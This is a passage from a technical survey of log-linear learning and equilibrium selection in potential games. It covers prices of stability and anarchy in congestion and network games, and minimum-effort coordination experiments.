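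In other games, the selected equilibrium is better for the players. Auletta and colleagues analyse a congestion game with three players and six facilities, where the cost of using a facility is its number of users. Each player can choose a bundle of two facilities or a bundle of three. Everyone choosing the small bundle is an equilibrium with a total cost of 6, and everyone choosing the large one is an equilibrium with a total cost of 15. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.5, the worst possible among congestion games with linear costs and at least three players. Yet even random choices have an average total cost of only 13.5, and the average falls steadily towards 6 as β grows. Players can easily leave the bad equilibrium, since any of them can switch bundles without loss.

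Average welfare also doesn't show how payoffs are divided between players. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If one crosses and the other waits, they get 3 and 1, and otherwise both get nothing. The two equilibria have the same potential, so play spends equal time in each. Average welfare is below the equilibrium level of 4 at every level of noise, but only slightly when noise is low. Each driver then gets nearly 2 on average, and neither is permanently the one who waits. Auletta and colleagues note this fairness in games where the players want to choose different actions.

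Even when the potential maximiser is also the welfare optimum, players may spend little time there, although it is the most likely single profile. In what Auletta and colleagues call the OR game, each of n players loses 1 unless all of them choose 0. All players have the same payoff, so the potential maximiser is also the optimum. With 20 players and β = 10, the optimum is about 22,000 times as likely as any other profile, but there are more than a million other profiles, so the players are at the optimum only about 2 per cent of the time. They spend more than half their time there only if β exceeds 13.9, and at such low noise they take a very long time to reach it.

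### The cost of leaving an equilibrium

Detailed balance gives an exact formula, but it fails if the rule or the game changes much. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) presents a method for finding the stochastically stable profiles without detailed balance. The method works for any finite game and almost any rule about who may move when, as long as players choose with logit probabilities.

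The argument starts from the waste of a transition. Each revising player contributes the best payoff available against the others' current actions minus the payoff of the action the player chooses, and the waste is the sum of these differences. When β is large, a transition with waste w has probability roughly exp(−βw), so transitions with more waste are less likely.

A tree for a target profile has one arrow out of every other profile, arranged so that following the arrows from any profile leads to the target. The tree's waste is the sum of the waste of its arrows. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove that a profile is stochastically stable exactly when one of its trees has the lowest waste of any tree, whatever its target.

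In the stag hunt, with one hunter moving at a time, a tree that leads to hare-hare must include a path out of stag-stag. One hunter switches to hare at a loss of 1 and the other then gains by switching, so the waste is 1. A tree that leads to stag-stag must include a path out of hare-hare, which brings a waste of 3. A tree that leads to a mismatch must include paths out of both equilibria, so its waste is 4. Hare-hare has the least wasteful tree, and each of the three totals is 4 minus the potential of the target. In every exact potential game with single moves, the waste of the least wasteful tree to each state is likewise a constant minus that state's potential.

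### Why the potential must be exact

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer also found that log-linear learning need not select the potential maximiser outside exact potential games. It can fail to do so even in weighted potential games, where each player's gain is a fixed multiple of the change in potential.

A modified version of Maddux and colleagues' two-by-two example shows this. Its potential is 4 at A-A, 2 at B-B, 0 when the first player chooses A and the second B, and −6 when the first chooses B and the second A. From A-A, the smallest loss from a single switch is 4, when the second player switches. From B-B, it is 2, when the first player switches. Log-linear learning selects A-A because it is harder to leave.

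Suppose we triple the first player's payoffs. Neither player's ranking of their own actions changes, and the same function is now a weighted potential, still highest at A-A. But the first player loses 6 by leaving B-B, while the second still loses 4 by leaving A-A. Log-linear learning therefore selects B-B, where welfare is now 7, instead of A-A, where it is 17.

The rule in effect compares one player's losses with another's. As Auletta and colleagues note, multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number is equivalent to multiplying β by it. Scaling up only one player's payoffs is like raising β for that player alone, so that they make fewer mistakes than the others. Selecting the potential maximiser therefore requires all players' mistakes to respond equally strongly to gains and losses measured in a common unit. An engineer who programs the players can arrange this, but the definition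 of a game doesn't ensure it.

If the game has no potential, the chain still has a stationary distribution, but that distribution may not favour any profile. Auletta and colleagues calculate that in matching pennies, each of the four profiles has a long-run probability of one quarter at every level of noise.

Small departures from an exact potential matter less. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) show in *Dynamics in near-potential games* that games close to a potential game inherit many of its dynamic properties under several learning rules, including log-linear learning. How close the game must be depends on the noise, because the rule multiplies payoff differences by β. If two equilibria have nearly equal potential, a slight change in payoffs barely changes the players' average behaviour at moderate noise, but can reverse which equilibrium is selected as the noise goes to zero.

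### When several players move at once

The detailed-balance proof also relies on only one player moving at a time. Partly for this reason, *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) calls the selection of potential maximisers a "knife-edge result".

In an example from Coucheney and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they both choose B, and both get 1 otherwise. If only one player may revise in each round, the players spend almost all their time in the three profiles where both get 1, which are the potential maximisers. But if both may revise in the same round, they can both switch from A to B without either making a mistake, because each is indifferent between the two actions when the other plays A. The worst profile, B-B, is then stochastically stable, even though it is not an equilibrium and the players have identical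 interests.

A stochastically stable profile can still be rare. As noise vanishes, the bad profile's share tends to 1/33 (about 3 per cent) if each player independently revises with probability one half in each round, and to about 0.4 per cent if that probability is one tenth.

Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, measured how much simultaneous moves can worsen outcomes in load-balancing games. Each player has a job to place on one of m identical machines and wants a machine with a low load. An outcome is better for society when the fullest machine has a lower load. The table gives the highest ratio, over all such games, of the fullest machine's load to its lowest possible value, for the worst and best outcomes in each column.

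| | Potential minimisers (single moves) | All pure equilibria | Stochastically stable profiles, independent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Between 19/18 and 3/2 | 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) | m |
| Best outcome | 1 | 1 | 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) |

The upper bound of 3/2 comes from earlier work by Asadpour and Saberi on potential minimisers. These games have only a weighted potential when jobs differ in size, so log-linear learning is guaranteed to select the potential minimisers only if all jobs are the same size.

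Jobs of equal size are enough to produce the ratio of m. Suppose there are two machines and 99 jobs of size 1. The optimal arrangements put 50 jobs on one machine and 49 on the other, and they also minimise the potential. A job on the fuller machine is indifferent about moving, because it would still face a load of 50 if it moved alone. But if all 50 move at once, the other machine ends up with all 99 jobs. Every other arrangement can arise in the same way, without any mistakes, so all arrangements are stochastically stable. The worst has a maximum load of 99, compared with 50 at the optimum, and the ratio approaches 2 as the number of jobs grows. With m machines it approaches m, which is the highest ratio any arrangement can have.

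The typical outcome is much better. If each job revises with probability one half and noise is negligible, the fuller machine usually holds about 66 jobs. In the next round, about half of them move to the other machine, which becomes the fuller one, and the cycle repeats. All 99 jobs would end up on one machine only if every job on the fuller machine revised in the same round. If each job revises with probability one tenth, the fuller machine usually holds about 52 jobs. Penna acknowledges that bounds based on stochastic stability can be too pessimistic when players seldom revise.

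The lower right entry of the table is harder to dismiss, because it applies to the best of the selected outcomes. Penna's example has three machines, three large jobs of size about three-quarters each, and many tiny jobs with a total size of three-quarters. At the optimum, each machine has one large job and a third of the tiny ones, for a load of 1. But groups of tiny jobs can move between machines at no loss until this arrangement breaks up. In another equilibrium, two large jobs share a machine with a load of almost 1.5, and any job that moved would lose slightly. In the limit of vanishing noise, the players spend all their time at equilibria of this second kind.

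Simultaneous moves are sometimes harmless. Penna also studied the network games introduced by Anshelevich and colleagues, in which players split the cost of each link. If all players connect the same two points and one link is cheaper than the others, they still select that link. This can fail when the players' connections start at different points. In a two-player example, one of the selected profiles costs 5, more than both the optimum (3) and the worst equilibrium (4).

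In the stag hunt, log-linear learning selects the potential maximiser under any revision schedule, meaning any rule for which players revise their actions at each step. Alos-Ferrer and Netzer (2015) proved in *Robust stochastic stability* that this holds for every symmetric, two-action game that is supermodular, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more of the other players use it. If both hunters switch from stag to hare together, the total waste is 2, compared with 1 if one switches first and the other follows. Allowing joint moves therefore doesn't create a lower-waste path from stag to hare.

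Their 2016 paper covers a broader class of games. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates from it alone gets a lower payoff. Suppose that from every profile some sequence of best replies, made by one player at a time, leads to a strict equilibrium, and that each player at least sometimes moves alone. Then all stochastically stable profiles are strict equilibria. This rules out the stable non-equilibria above, which depend on ties, but it does not guarantee that the players end up at the strict equilibrium with the highest potential.

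### Variants that keep the selection

Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, asked how far one can relax the assumptions and still have only potential maximisers be stochastically stable. They had engineered systems in mind, such as teams of sensors, where it can be impractical to have players move one at a time, let them choose from all their actions, or tell them the payoffs of actions they haven't tried.

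Log-linear learning still selects the potential maximiser when players can move simultaneously, provided that simultaneous moves become rare enough as the noise falls. Suppose each player revises in a round with probability exp(−βr), for some r. Each revising player then adds r to the resistance of a transition. Every transition in a tree needs at least one reviser, and a second reviser adds an extra r. If r is larger than the total waste of any tree of single moves, the trees with the least resistance contain no simultaneous moves, and the earlier result holds. The drawback is that most players keep the same action most of the time.

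A different problem arises when a player's choice of actions is limited, as when a robot can move only to a neighbouring position. *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (Shamma, 2010) gives a game with identical interests in which one player chooses U or D and the other chooses L, M or R. Both players get the payoff in the table.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 10 | −10 | −10 |

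If all actions are always available, log-linear learning selects D-L, where the payoff is 10. Suppose instead that the second player can move between L and R only through M. To get from U-R to D-L, that player must first move to M, which gives up 9. From M the player could return to R for 9, so moving to L for 0 gives up another 9. The total is 18, while getting from D-L to U-R still gives up only 10. The players therefore end up at U-R, the worse equilibrium.

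Marden and Shamma's solution is binary log-linear learning. The player who may move picks one available alternative at random and compares it only with the current action, using the same exponential probabilities. At M, the second player now compares L with M, which both give a payoff of 0, so moving to L gives up no payoff. Leaving U-R requires giving up 9 in total and leaving D-L requires giving up 10, so the process again selects D-L.

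Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018), in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem's two conditions. Each player must be able to get from any action to any other in some number of steps, and every step must be reversible. The earlier proof shows why these suffice. Let $c_i(a_i)$ be the number of alternatives that player i can consider when using action $a_i$. Detailed balance then holds for

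$$\pi(a) \propto e^{\beta \Phi(a)} \prod_i c_i(a_i),$$

because the chance of considering a particular alternative is $1/c_i(a_i)$, which cancels the new factor. The product does not depend on β, so the potential still decides the outcome as β grows. Maddux and colleagues study the version in which all actions are available, and value it because a player needs to know only two payoffs per round.

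Players who know only their own action and the payoff they have just received can use a third variant. As Shamma describes it, each player remembers a baseline action and the payoff it gave. In most rounds the player repeats the baseline, but with a small probability ε they try another action at random. After an experiment, they adopt the new action or return to the baseline, with odds that depend exponentially on the two payoffs. Experiments have to be rare because two players who experiment at the same time cannot tell which of them caused a change in payoff. Marden and Shamma again find that, under suitable conditions, only potential maximisers are stochastically stable.

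Later papers try to recover some of the speed lost to these precautions. Hasanbeig and Pavel let groups of players revise simultaneously, with each player considering a single alternative. *Priority Based Synchronization for Faster Learning in Games* (2022) constructs a simultaneous scheme that keeps every transition of the one-at-a-time process and makes each exactly as hard as before when the noise is small.

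### Other kinds of mistakes

In log-linear learning, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff the player loses by making it. In many other models of equilibrium selection, players usually choose a best reply but, with a small probability ε, choose at random, regardless of how much payoff they might lose. Two papers from 1993, one by Peyton Young and the other by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, made these uniform mistakes a standard assumption.

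When mistakes are uniform, the chance of leaving an equilibrium depends on how many mistakes it takes, not on how much payoff they lose. In the stag hunt with two hunters, a single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and from a mismatch the hunters are equally likely to reach either one. So as ε goes to zero, they spend half their time at each, and average welfare approaches 7. Under log-linear learning it approaches 6, because a hunter at hare-hare is much less likely to make a mistake than a hunter at stag-stag.

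The advantage disappears in a large population. Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs. Hunting stag is the best reply only if about three-quarters of the others hunt stag. It takes about 25 mistakes to leave the all-stag state and about 75 to leave the all-hare state, so uniform mistakes also select hare. Young obtained a similar result for players who respond to a small sample of past play, which Shamma summarises as the stochastic stability of risk dominance.

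With more than two players per game, the way the probability of a mistake depends on the payoff lost can change which equilibrium is selected. In van Damme's stag hunt, each hunter gets 1 if everyone hunts stag, a stag hunter otherwise gets 0, and a hare hunter gets x. Suppose three hunters move one at a time. They leave all-stag after one hunter makes a mistake that lowers that hunter's payoff by 1 − x. They leave all-hare only after two hunters have each made a mistake that lowers their own payoff by x.

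A third choice rule, probit, adds normally distributed noise to each payoff. The difficulty of making a mistake then grows with the square of the payoff lost. Comparing the two ways of leaving equilibrium gives a different condition under each choice rule.

| Kind of mistake | Cost of leaving all-stag | Cost of leaving all-hare | All-stag is selected if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2 | Never |
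| Logit | 1 − x | 2x | x is below 1/3 |
| Probit | (1 − x)² | 2x² | x is below about 0.41 |

A stag is worth 1 to each hunter. If a hare is worth 0.2, logit mistakes lead the hunters to the stag, while uniform mistakes leave them with hares. If a hare is worth 0.4, only probit mistakes lead to the stag. Log-linear learning thus selects the potential maximiser because its mistakes have the logit form, and other plausible kinds of mistake can leave the players better or worse off. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) analyses all three kinds of mistake in one framework for large populations that choose between two strategies.

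James Bergin and Barton Lipman extended the objection in 1996, showing that if the probability of a mistake may depend on the current state in any way, a suitable choice of probabilities can select any strict equilibrium. For example, let the two stag hunters make mistakes with probability ε at hare-hare and ε² at stag-stag, perhaps because they take more care when they are doing well. They leave stag-stag far less often than hare-hare, and as ε goes to zero they spend all their time hunting stag, even though the payoffs and the potential have not changed. Staudigl (2012) lists this work, together with Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's results on simultaneous moves, among the reasons this approach to equilibrium selection is not robust.

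## How much welfare is lost when potential and welfare disagree?

In the stag hunt, the potential maximiser gives the hunters three-quarters of the best possible welfare. The loss can be far larger in other games, even those with two players and two actions, and it has no general limit.

Suppose two players get 100 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 99.5. Both A-A and B-B are equilibria. A player who switches from A-A while the other stays loses 0.5, and a player who does the same from B-B loses 1. If we set the potential to 0 at a mismatch, it is 0.5 at A-A and 1 at B-B. As the noise vanishes, log-linear learning therefore settles on B-B, where total welfare is 2, compared with 200 at A-A. If both players chose at random, total welfare would average about 100.

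As in the stag hunt, the potential maximiser is the equilibrium where a player loses more by deviating alone, even if both players' payoffs there are low. Adding the same amount to both of a player's payoffs when the partner chooses A changes only the nonstrategic part of the game. The loss from leaving A-A stays at 0.5, but A-A becomes better for both players. If the payoffs rise from 100 and 99.5 to 1,000,000 and 999,999.5, the potential maximiser gives the players a millionth of the maximum welfare.

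Therefore, only restrictions on the payoffs can limit the loss. The best-known limits apply to cost games in which players share resources, because total cost and the potential then add up the same prices in different ways.

### A bound from comparing potential with cost

Let C be the players' total cost, and suppose that there are positive constants λ and μ such that, at every profile,

$$\frac{C}{\lambda} \le \Phi \le \mu\, C.$$

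Let s be a potential minimiser and o a profile with the lowest total cost. Then

$$C(s) \le \lambda\,\Phi(s) \le \lambda\,\Phi(o) \le \lambda\mu\, C(o).$$

The first and last steps use the assumption, and the middle step holds because s minimises the potential. So the potential minimiser costs at most λμ times as much as the optimum. Since it is an equilibrium, the price of stability is also at most λμ.

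The middle step requires only that the equilibrium's potential be no higher than the optimum's. If players start at the optimum and improve one at a time, every move lowers the potential, so the bound also holds for the equilibrium where they stop. A similar bound holds when play is somewhat noisy. If the average potential is ρ times the minimum, the average cost is at most ρλμ times the optimal cost.

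With the inequalities reversed, the same argument shows that a potential maximiser achieves at least 1/(λμ) of the best welfare. Adding a constant to the potential can make λμ smaller without changing the maximiser. But in the two-action game above, no constant brings λμ below 100, and the players end up with a hundredth of the best welfare.

### Shared network costs

Anshelevich and colleagues used this argument for networks in which the users of each link split its cost equally. The total cost is the sum of the costs of all links in use. In the potential, a link with cost c and k users contributes c + c/2 + … + c/k, which is c times the harmonic number $H_k$ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With n users, the potential therefore lies between the total cost and $H_n$ times the total cost. So λ is 1, μ is $H_n$, and the potential minimiser costs at most $H_n$ times the optimum. $H_n$ grows like the natural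 logarithm of n and is about 2.9 for ten users, 5.2 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million, whereas the worst equilibrium can cost n times the optimum.

If links run in only one direction, no smaller bound holds, even for the best equilibrium. In the standard example, user i can pay 1/i for a private link or join a common link that costs slightly more than 1. If four users share a common link that costs 1.04, each pays 0.26, so user 4 prefers a private link at 0.25. The other three then pay about 0.35 each, and user 3 leaves for a private link at 0.33. Users 2 and 1 follow. The only equilibrium consists of four private links and costs about 2.08, about twice the optimum. As the price of the common link approaches 1, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost approaches $H_4$.

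A different learning rule could not help these users, because they have no other equilibrium to reach. It could help in a similar network where 100 users each have a private link that costs 1, and the common link costs 20. If everyone shares the common link, each user pays 0.20 and the total is 20. If everyone uses a private link, the total is 100, but nobody wants to switch, since a user alone on the common link would pay the full 20. The potential is about 103.7 with everyone on the common link and 100 with everyone on private links. Its minimiser is therefore the worst equilibrium, which costs five times as much as the best, even though the price of stability is 1. As in the stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do too. Here, the common link is cheaper than a private one only when more than 20 users share it.

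Much less is certain about networks whose links run both ways. Mamageishvili and Mihalák (2015), in *Multicast Network Design Game on a Ring*, report an upper bound of $H_{n/2}$ on the price of stability, but the worst example known at the time had a price of stability of only about 2.245. They call closing this gap a major open problem.

### Costs that rise with congestion

On a congested road, the potential is lower than the total cost because it leaves out part of the delay that drivers cause one another. Suppose each of the x users of a resource pays ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative. The resource adds ax² + bx to the total cost and ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to the potential, so its contribution to the potential is between half and all of its contribution to the cost. Therefore λ is 2, μ is 1, and in any congestion game with these affine costs, the potential minimiser costs at most twice as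 much as the optimum. If costs are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, the same comparison gives a bound of d + 1.

The bound weakens as costs rise more steeply. *Nonatomic Non-Cooperative Neighbourhood Balancing Games* (2023) states the condition for a continuous mass of players who spread themselves over the vertices of a graph. If every cost function f satisfies

$$\int_0^x f(t)\,dt \ge \gamma\, x f(x)$$

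for some γ of at most one half, the price of stability is at most 1/γ. The left side corresponds to the potential and xf(x) to the total cost. When f stays low and then jumps, γ has to be small.

The welfare loss can be large when a road is near its capacity. Suppose a road takes 1 minute with up to 99 drivers and 60 minutes with 100. Ninety-nine drivers have no other route, and the hundredth can choose between this road and a 61-minute detour. That driver saves a minute by taking the road, but total travel time rises from 160 minutes to 6,000. The potential is 159 if the driver takes the road and 160 if the driver takes the detour, because it includes the minute saved but not the delay to the other 99 drivers.

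For affine costs, the factor of 2 is too pessimistic. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, lowered it to 1.6 by also using the fact that the potential minimiser is an equilibrium. Let a resource have x users at the minimiser s and y users at the optimum o. No player at s gains by switching alone to their choice at o, and a player who switched would find at most x + 1 users on each resource. Adding this up over the players gives

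$$C(s) \le \sum y\,\bigl(a(x+1) + b\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the resources. The potential at s is at most the potential at o. Doubling both sides gives

$$C(s) + \sum (a+b)\,x \le C(o) + \sum (a+b)\,y.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$2\,C(s) \le \sum a\,(xy + y^2 + 2y - x) + \sum b\,(3y - x).$$

For whole numbers x and y, xy + 2y − x is never more than x²/8 + 2y². The right side is therefore at most C(s)/8 + 3C(o), and rearranging gives C(s) ≤ 1.6 C(o).

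Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also constructed games where the ratio approaches 1 + √3/3, or about 1.577. Every player in these games has one choice that is best whatever the others do. The loss comes entirely from the players' incentives, so neither a different learning rule nor a mediator who recommends actions can reduce it. Later work settled the price of stability at this value, according to *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018). The paper lists affine congestion games among several classes where analysing the potential minimiser gives its exact value.

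The gap between the price of stability (about 1.577) and the price of anarchy (2.5) widens for steeper costs. For polynomial costs of degree d, the price of stability grows in proportion to d, while the price of anarchy grows exponentially. But these results require players of equal size. If some players put more load on a resource than others, the game generally has no potential, and Christodoulou and colleagues prove that even the price of stability can then grow exponentially in d. With affine costs, a potential still exists for players of different sizes, and it bounds the price of stability by 2.

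### Between the best and the worst equilibrium

Most of these results came from attempts to bound the price of stability, which used the potential minimiser because it was an easy equilibrium to analyse. In 2009, Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi studied the quality of the potential minimisers themselves, because noisy best-response play spends most of its time at them. They examined load-balancing games and congestion games with polynomial costs, and Penna credits them with showing that the price of anarchy can be too pessimistic for both.

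One measure of this loss is the price of anarchy restricted to potential minimisers, which has several names. Asadpour and Saberi call it the "inefficiency ratio of stable equilibria". Yasushi Kawase and Kazuhisa Makino call it the "potential-optimal price of anarchy", and use "potential-optimal price of stability" when the measure takes the minimiser with the lowest social cost among several that tie. Penna calls it the "logit price of anarchy". The "price of stochastic anarchy" is a different measure, for players who imitate one another.

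In any single game, the restricted measure lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy. The table gives the worst ratio to the optimum over all games of each kind.

| Game | Best equilibrium | Potential minimiser | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine congestion costs | About 1.577 | About 1.577 | 2.5 |
| Affine costs, everyone picks k resources from one list | 4/3 | 4/3 | Above 4/3, below 2.16 |
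| Load balancing on m machines | 1 | Between 7/6 and 4/3 | 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) |
| Shared costs, one-way links | $H_n$ | $H_n$ | n |
| Shared costs, ring with one destination | 4/3 | Between 1.99992 and 2 | n |
| Shared costs, two-way links, a user at every point | A constant | Grows at least like √(log log n), at most like √(log n) | n |

The potential minimiser is not necessarily the best equilibrium in each game, even when the figures in two columns are equal. It was the worst equilibrium in the game with 100 private links and a common link.

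A potential minimiser often improves on the worst equilibrium because even moves by several players at once cannot lower its potential. In a load-balancing game with two machines and jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1, putting both large jobs on one machine gives loads of 4 and 2. This is an equilibrium, since a large job that moved alone would still face a load of 4. But swapping a large job for a small one makes both loads 3 and lowers the potential, the sum of the squared loads, from 20 to 18.

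Mamageishvili and Penna (2015), in *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria*, used such swaps of whole bundles of jobs to show that the maximum load at a potential minimiser is at most 4/3 of its lowest possible value, which improves on Asadpour and Saberi's bound of 3/2. They also raised the lower bound to 7/6 with a family of examples. One small example has four machines and jobs of sizes 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. The best arrangement has loads of 9, 9, 9 and 7. Putting a job of size 3 with the job of size 7 allows loads of 10, 8, 8 and 8. Both arrangements minimise the potential, since the squared loads sum to 292 in each, but the maximum load is a ninth higher in the second. With more machines, the ratio approaches 7/6.

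These figures describe the potential minimisers, and log-linear learning may not select them when jobs differ in size or move simultaneously.

Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Potential Function Minimizers of Combinatorial Congestion Games*, applied the idea of joint moves to congestion games. They assume that the difference between the potential minimiser and the optimum can be split into small changes. Each change adds or removes at most one user on any resource, brings use closer to the optimum, and can be made on its own. Routing games in which all drivers share a starting point and a destination satisfy this condition, because the difference between two traffic patterns splits into loops. Rerouting traffic around a loop may require several drivers to switch routes together, so the equilibrium condition, which considers only one driver switching at a time, does not cover it.

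None of these changes can lower the potential. With x users of a resource at the minimiser, y at the optimum and a cost per user of c, adding up the changes gives

$$\sum_{x>y} (x-y)\,c(x) \le \sum_{x<y} (y-x)\,c(x+1).$$

The cost players would avoid by leaving the overused resources is at most the cost they would incur on the underused ones. The cost of an overused resource at the minimiser, x c(x), equals its cost at the optimum, y c(y), plus (x − y) c(x) and y(c(x) − c(y)). With affine costs, the last term is ay(x − y), which is at most ax²/4 and therefore at most x c(x)/4. The cost of an underused resource is at most y c(y) − (y − x) c(x + 1). Summing over all resources and applying the first inequality gives C(s) ≤ C(o) + C(s)/4, so the minimiser's cost is at most 4/3 of the optimum's.

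The bound is about 1.63 for quadratic costs. For polynomials of high degree d, it is roughly d/log d, compared with d + 1 for congestion games in general. Dimitris Fotakis proved these bounds in 2010 for drivers with the same start and destination. Kleer and Schäfer extended them to drivers who share only a starting point, and to players who each pick a fixed number of resources from their own list.

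Two roads are enough to approach 4/3. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers and a road that always takes 101 minutes. All of them take the first road, for a total of 10,000 minutes, while an even split would take 7,550. This is the only equilibrium, so the loss does not depend on which equilibrium is selected. More generally, *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all players choose one resource from the same list and costs never fall with use, every pure equilibrium has the same potential. Log-linear learning then does not select among them. When each player picks several resources, the worst equilibrium can be worse than the potential minimiser, as the second row of the table shows.

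When players share costs, the potential minimiser can be much better than the worst equilibrium and still not be the best one. Mamageishvili and Mihalák studied users around a ring who all want to connect to the same point. The optimum leaves out the most expensive link. They show that if a potential minimiser uses that link, the link costs no more than all the others together, so the whole ring, and therefore the minimiser, costs at most twice the optimum. They also found rings where the minimiser costs 1.99992 times the optimum. On a ring, the best equilibrium never costs more than 4/3 of the optimum. It comes close to this limit when two users can each connect directly for 2 or connect to each other for slightly more than 1. The optimum then costs just over 3, but each user prefers a direct link, for a total of 4.

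The best equilibrium and the potential minimiser can also differ in cost on networks with two-way links and a user at every point. In *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design*, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli (2013) proved that the best equilibrium costs at most a constant times the optimum, however many users there are. They could not have proved this by analysing the potential minimiser, because Kawase and Makino had shown that the ratio of its cost to the optimum can grow without limit. The bounds in the table's last row appear in Kawase's master's thesis, *ネットワークデザインゲームにおけるポテンシャル最小化* ("Minimising the potential in network design games"), and the pair published the work in 2013. The proven growth is extremely slow. The square root of log log n is about 1.4 for a thousand users and 1.7 for a billion, so the result matters more for theory than for networks of realistic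 size.

Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli find a low-cost equilibrium by starting from the optimum and following an algorithm that sets the order in which users move and sometimes moves them against their own interest. Their theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it is no reason to expect users who adjust on their own to reach it.

Finding the potential minimiser can be difficult too. Kleer and Schäfer give an efficient method for most of the games their bound covers. But Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard once players may use three resources at a time, even if all players have the same choices and no resource's cost falls with use. For affine costs, they give a fast algorithm that finds an outcome whose potential is at most 1.5 times the minimum. The comparison of potential with cost implies that this outcome costs at most three times the optimum, though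 it need not be an equilibrium. A planner who could impose an outcome would do better to minimise total cost directly, since a fast algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing comes within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

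## Do people in experiments play the potential maximiser?

Economists have tested this mostly with the minimum-effort game, a version of the stag hunt that allows any number of players and many levels of effort. Experimenters can vary the group size and the cost of effort, which together determine whether the same outcome maximises both the game's potential and its welfare.

### The minimum-effort game

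Each of n players chooses an effort. The lowest effort in the group determines what everyone produces, as when a team can't deliver until its slowest member has finished. Player i earns

$$u_i(e) = a\,\min(e_1,\dots,e_n) - b\,e_i, \qquad a > b > 0.$$

Every common effort level is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing alone. A player who adds a unit of effort loses b without raising the minimum, and one who drops a unit saves b but loses a. Everyone is better off at a higher common effort.

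When one player changes effort, that player's payoff changes through the minimum and through their own cost. The following function changes by the same amount, so it is an exact potential:

$$\Phi(e) = a\,\min(e_1,\dots,e_n) - b\sum_j e_j.$$

Welfare counts the benefit of the minimum n times instead of once. At a common effort e, the two are

$$\Phi = (a - nb)\,e, \qquad W = n(a - b)\,e.$$

Welfare is highest at the highest effort, whatever the group size. The potential is highest at the highest effort if nb is less than a, and at the lowest effort if nb is greater than a. So adding players can by itself move the potential maximiser away from the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Welfare and the potential differ because of the nonstrategic part of each player's payoff, which is b times the total effort of the others.

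Suppose a is 20 cents, b is 10 cents, and 15 people raise their effort by one level, one after another. The first 14 lose 10 cents each and the last gains 10 cents, so the potential falls by $1.30. But the last step also gives each of the other 14 players 20 cents, so welfare rises by $1.50.

Many experiments randomly draw new groups of n players from a larger pool each round. The threshold is still nb = a, where n is the size of the group, not the pool.

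### Large groups, pairs and free effort

The best-known experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose an effort level, a whole number from 1 to 7, with a at 20 cents, b at 10 cents and a fixed 60 cents added. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10. The players could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort in their group.

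Groups of 14 to 16 people first played ten rounds. Most then played a series in which effort was free, followed by another at the original cost. Finally, some played in pairs, either with a new partner each round or with the same partner throughout.

| Treatment | nb/a | Highest potential | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 7 to 8 | Effort 1 | 31% chose 7, 32% chose 5, 2% chose 1 | 72% at effort 1 by round 10 |
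| Large group, free effort | 0 | Effort 7 | 84% chose 7 | 96% at effort 7 by round 5 |
| Large group, original cost again | 7 to 8 | Effort 1 | 25% chose 7, 37% chose 1 | 84% at effort 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 1 | All common efforts tie | 37% chose 7, 23% chose 1 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner | 1 | All common efforts tie | 42% chose 7, 26% chose 1 | 90% at effort 7 within seven rounds |

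Monderer and Shapley (1996) pointed out that the potential maximiser predicts the outcome in the large groups, whether effort is costly or free. They had no explanation for this and cautioned that it might be a coincidence.

The free-effort treatment is weak evidence because a player there can never lose by choosing 7, so almost any theory predicts that people will. The costly treatments are more informative because payoff dominance, the criterion Harsanyi and Selten put first, selects effort 7, but the players moved to the lowest effort. They did so again when effort became costly after the free-effort rounds, even though nearly all of them had just been choosing 7.

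For pairs with a equal to 2b, the potential is −b times the difference between the two efforts, so it is zero at all seven equilibria and does not favour any of them. Under log-linear learning, two such players would divide their time equally among the seven as the noise vanished. This is at least compatible with the aimless drift of the pairs with changing partners, but it does not explain why fixed pairs climbed to effort 7. A player who will meet the same partner again can accept a loss now to encourage a higher effort later, and the potential of a single round does not account for this motive.

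### Learning from the last minimum

Crawford explains these results without using a potential. In this model, players expect the next minimum to be close to the last one and adjust their effort towards it. But players interpret past rounds differently from one another, so each choice also has a random component, which shrinks with experience.

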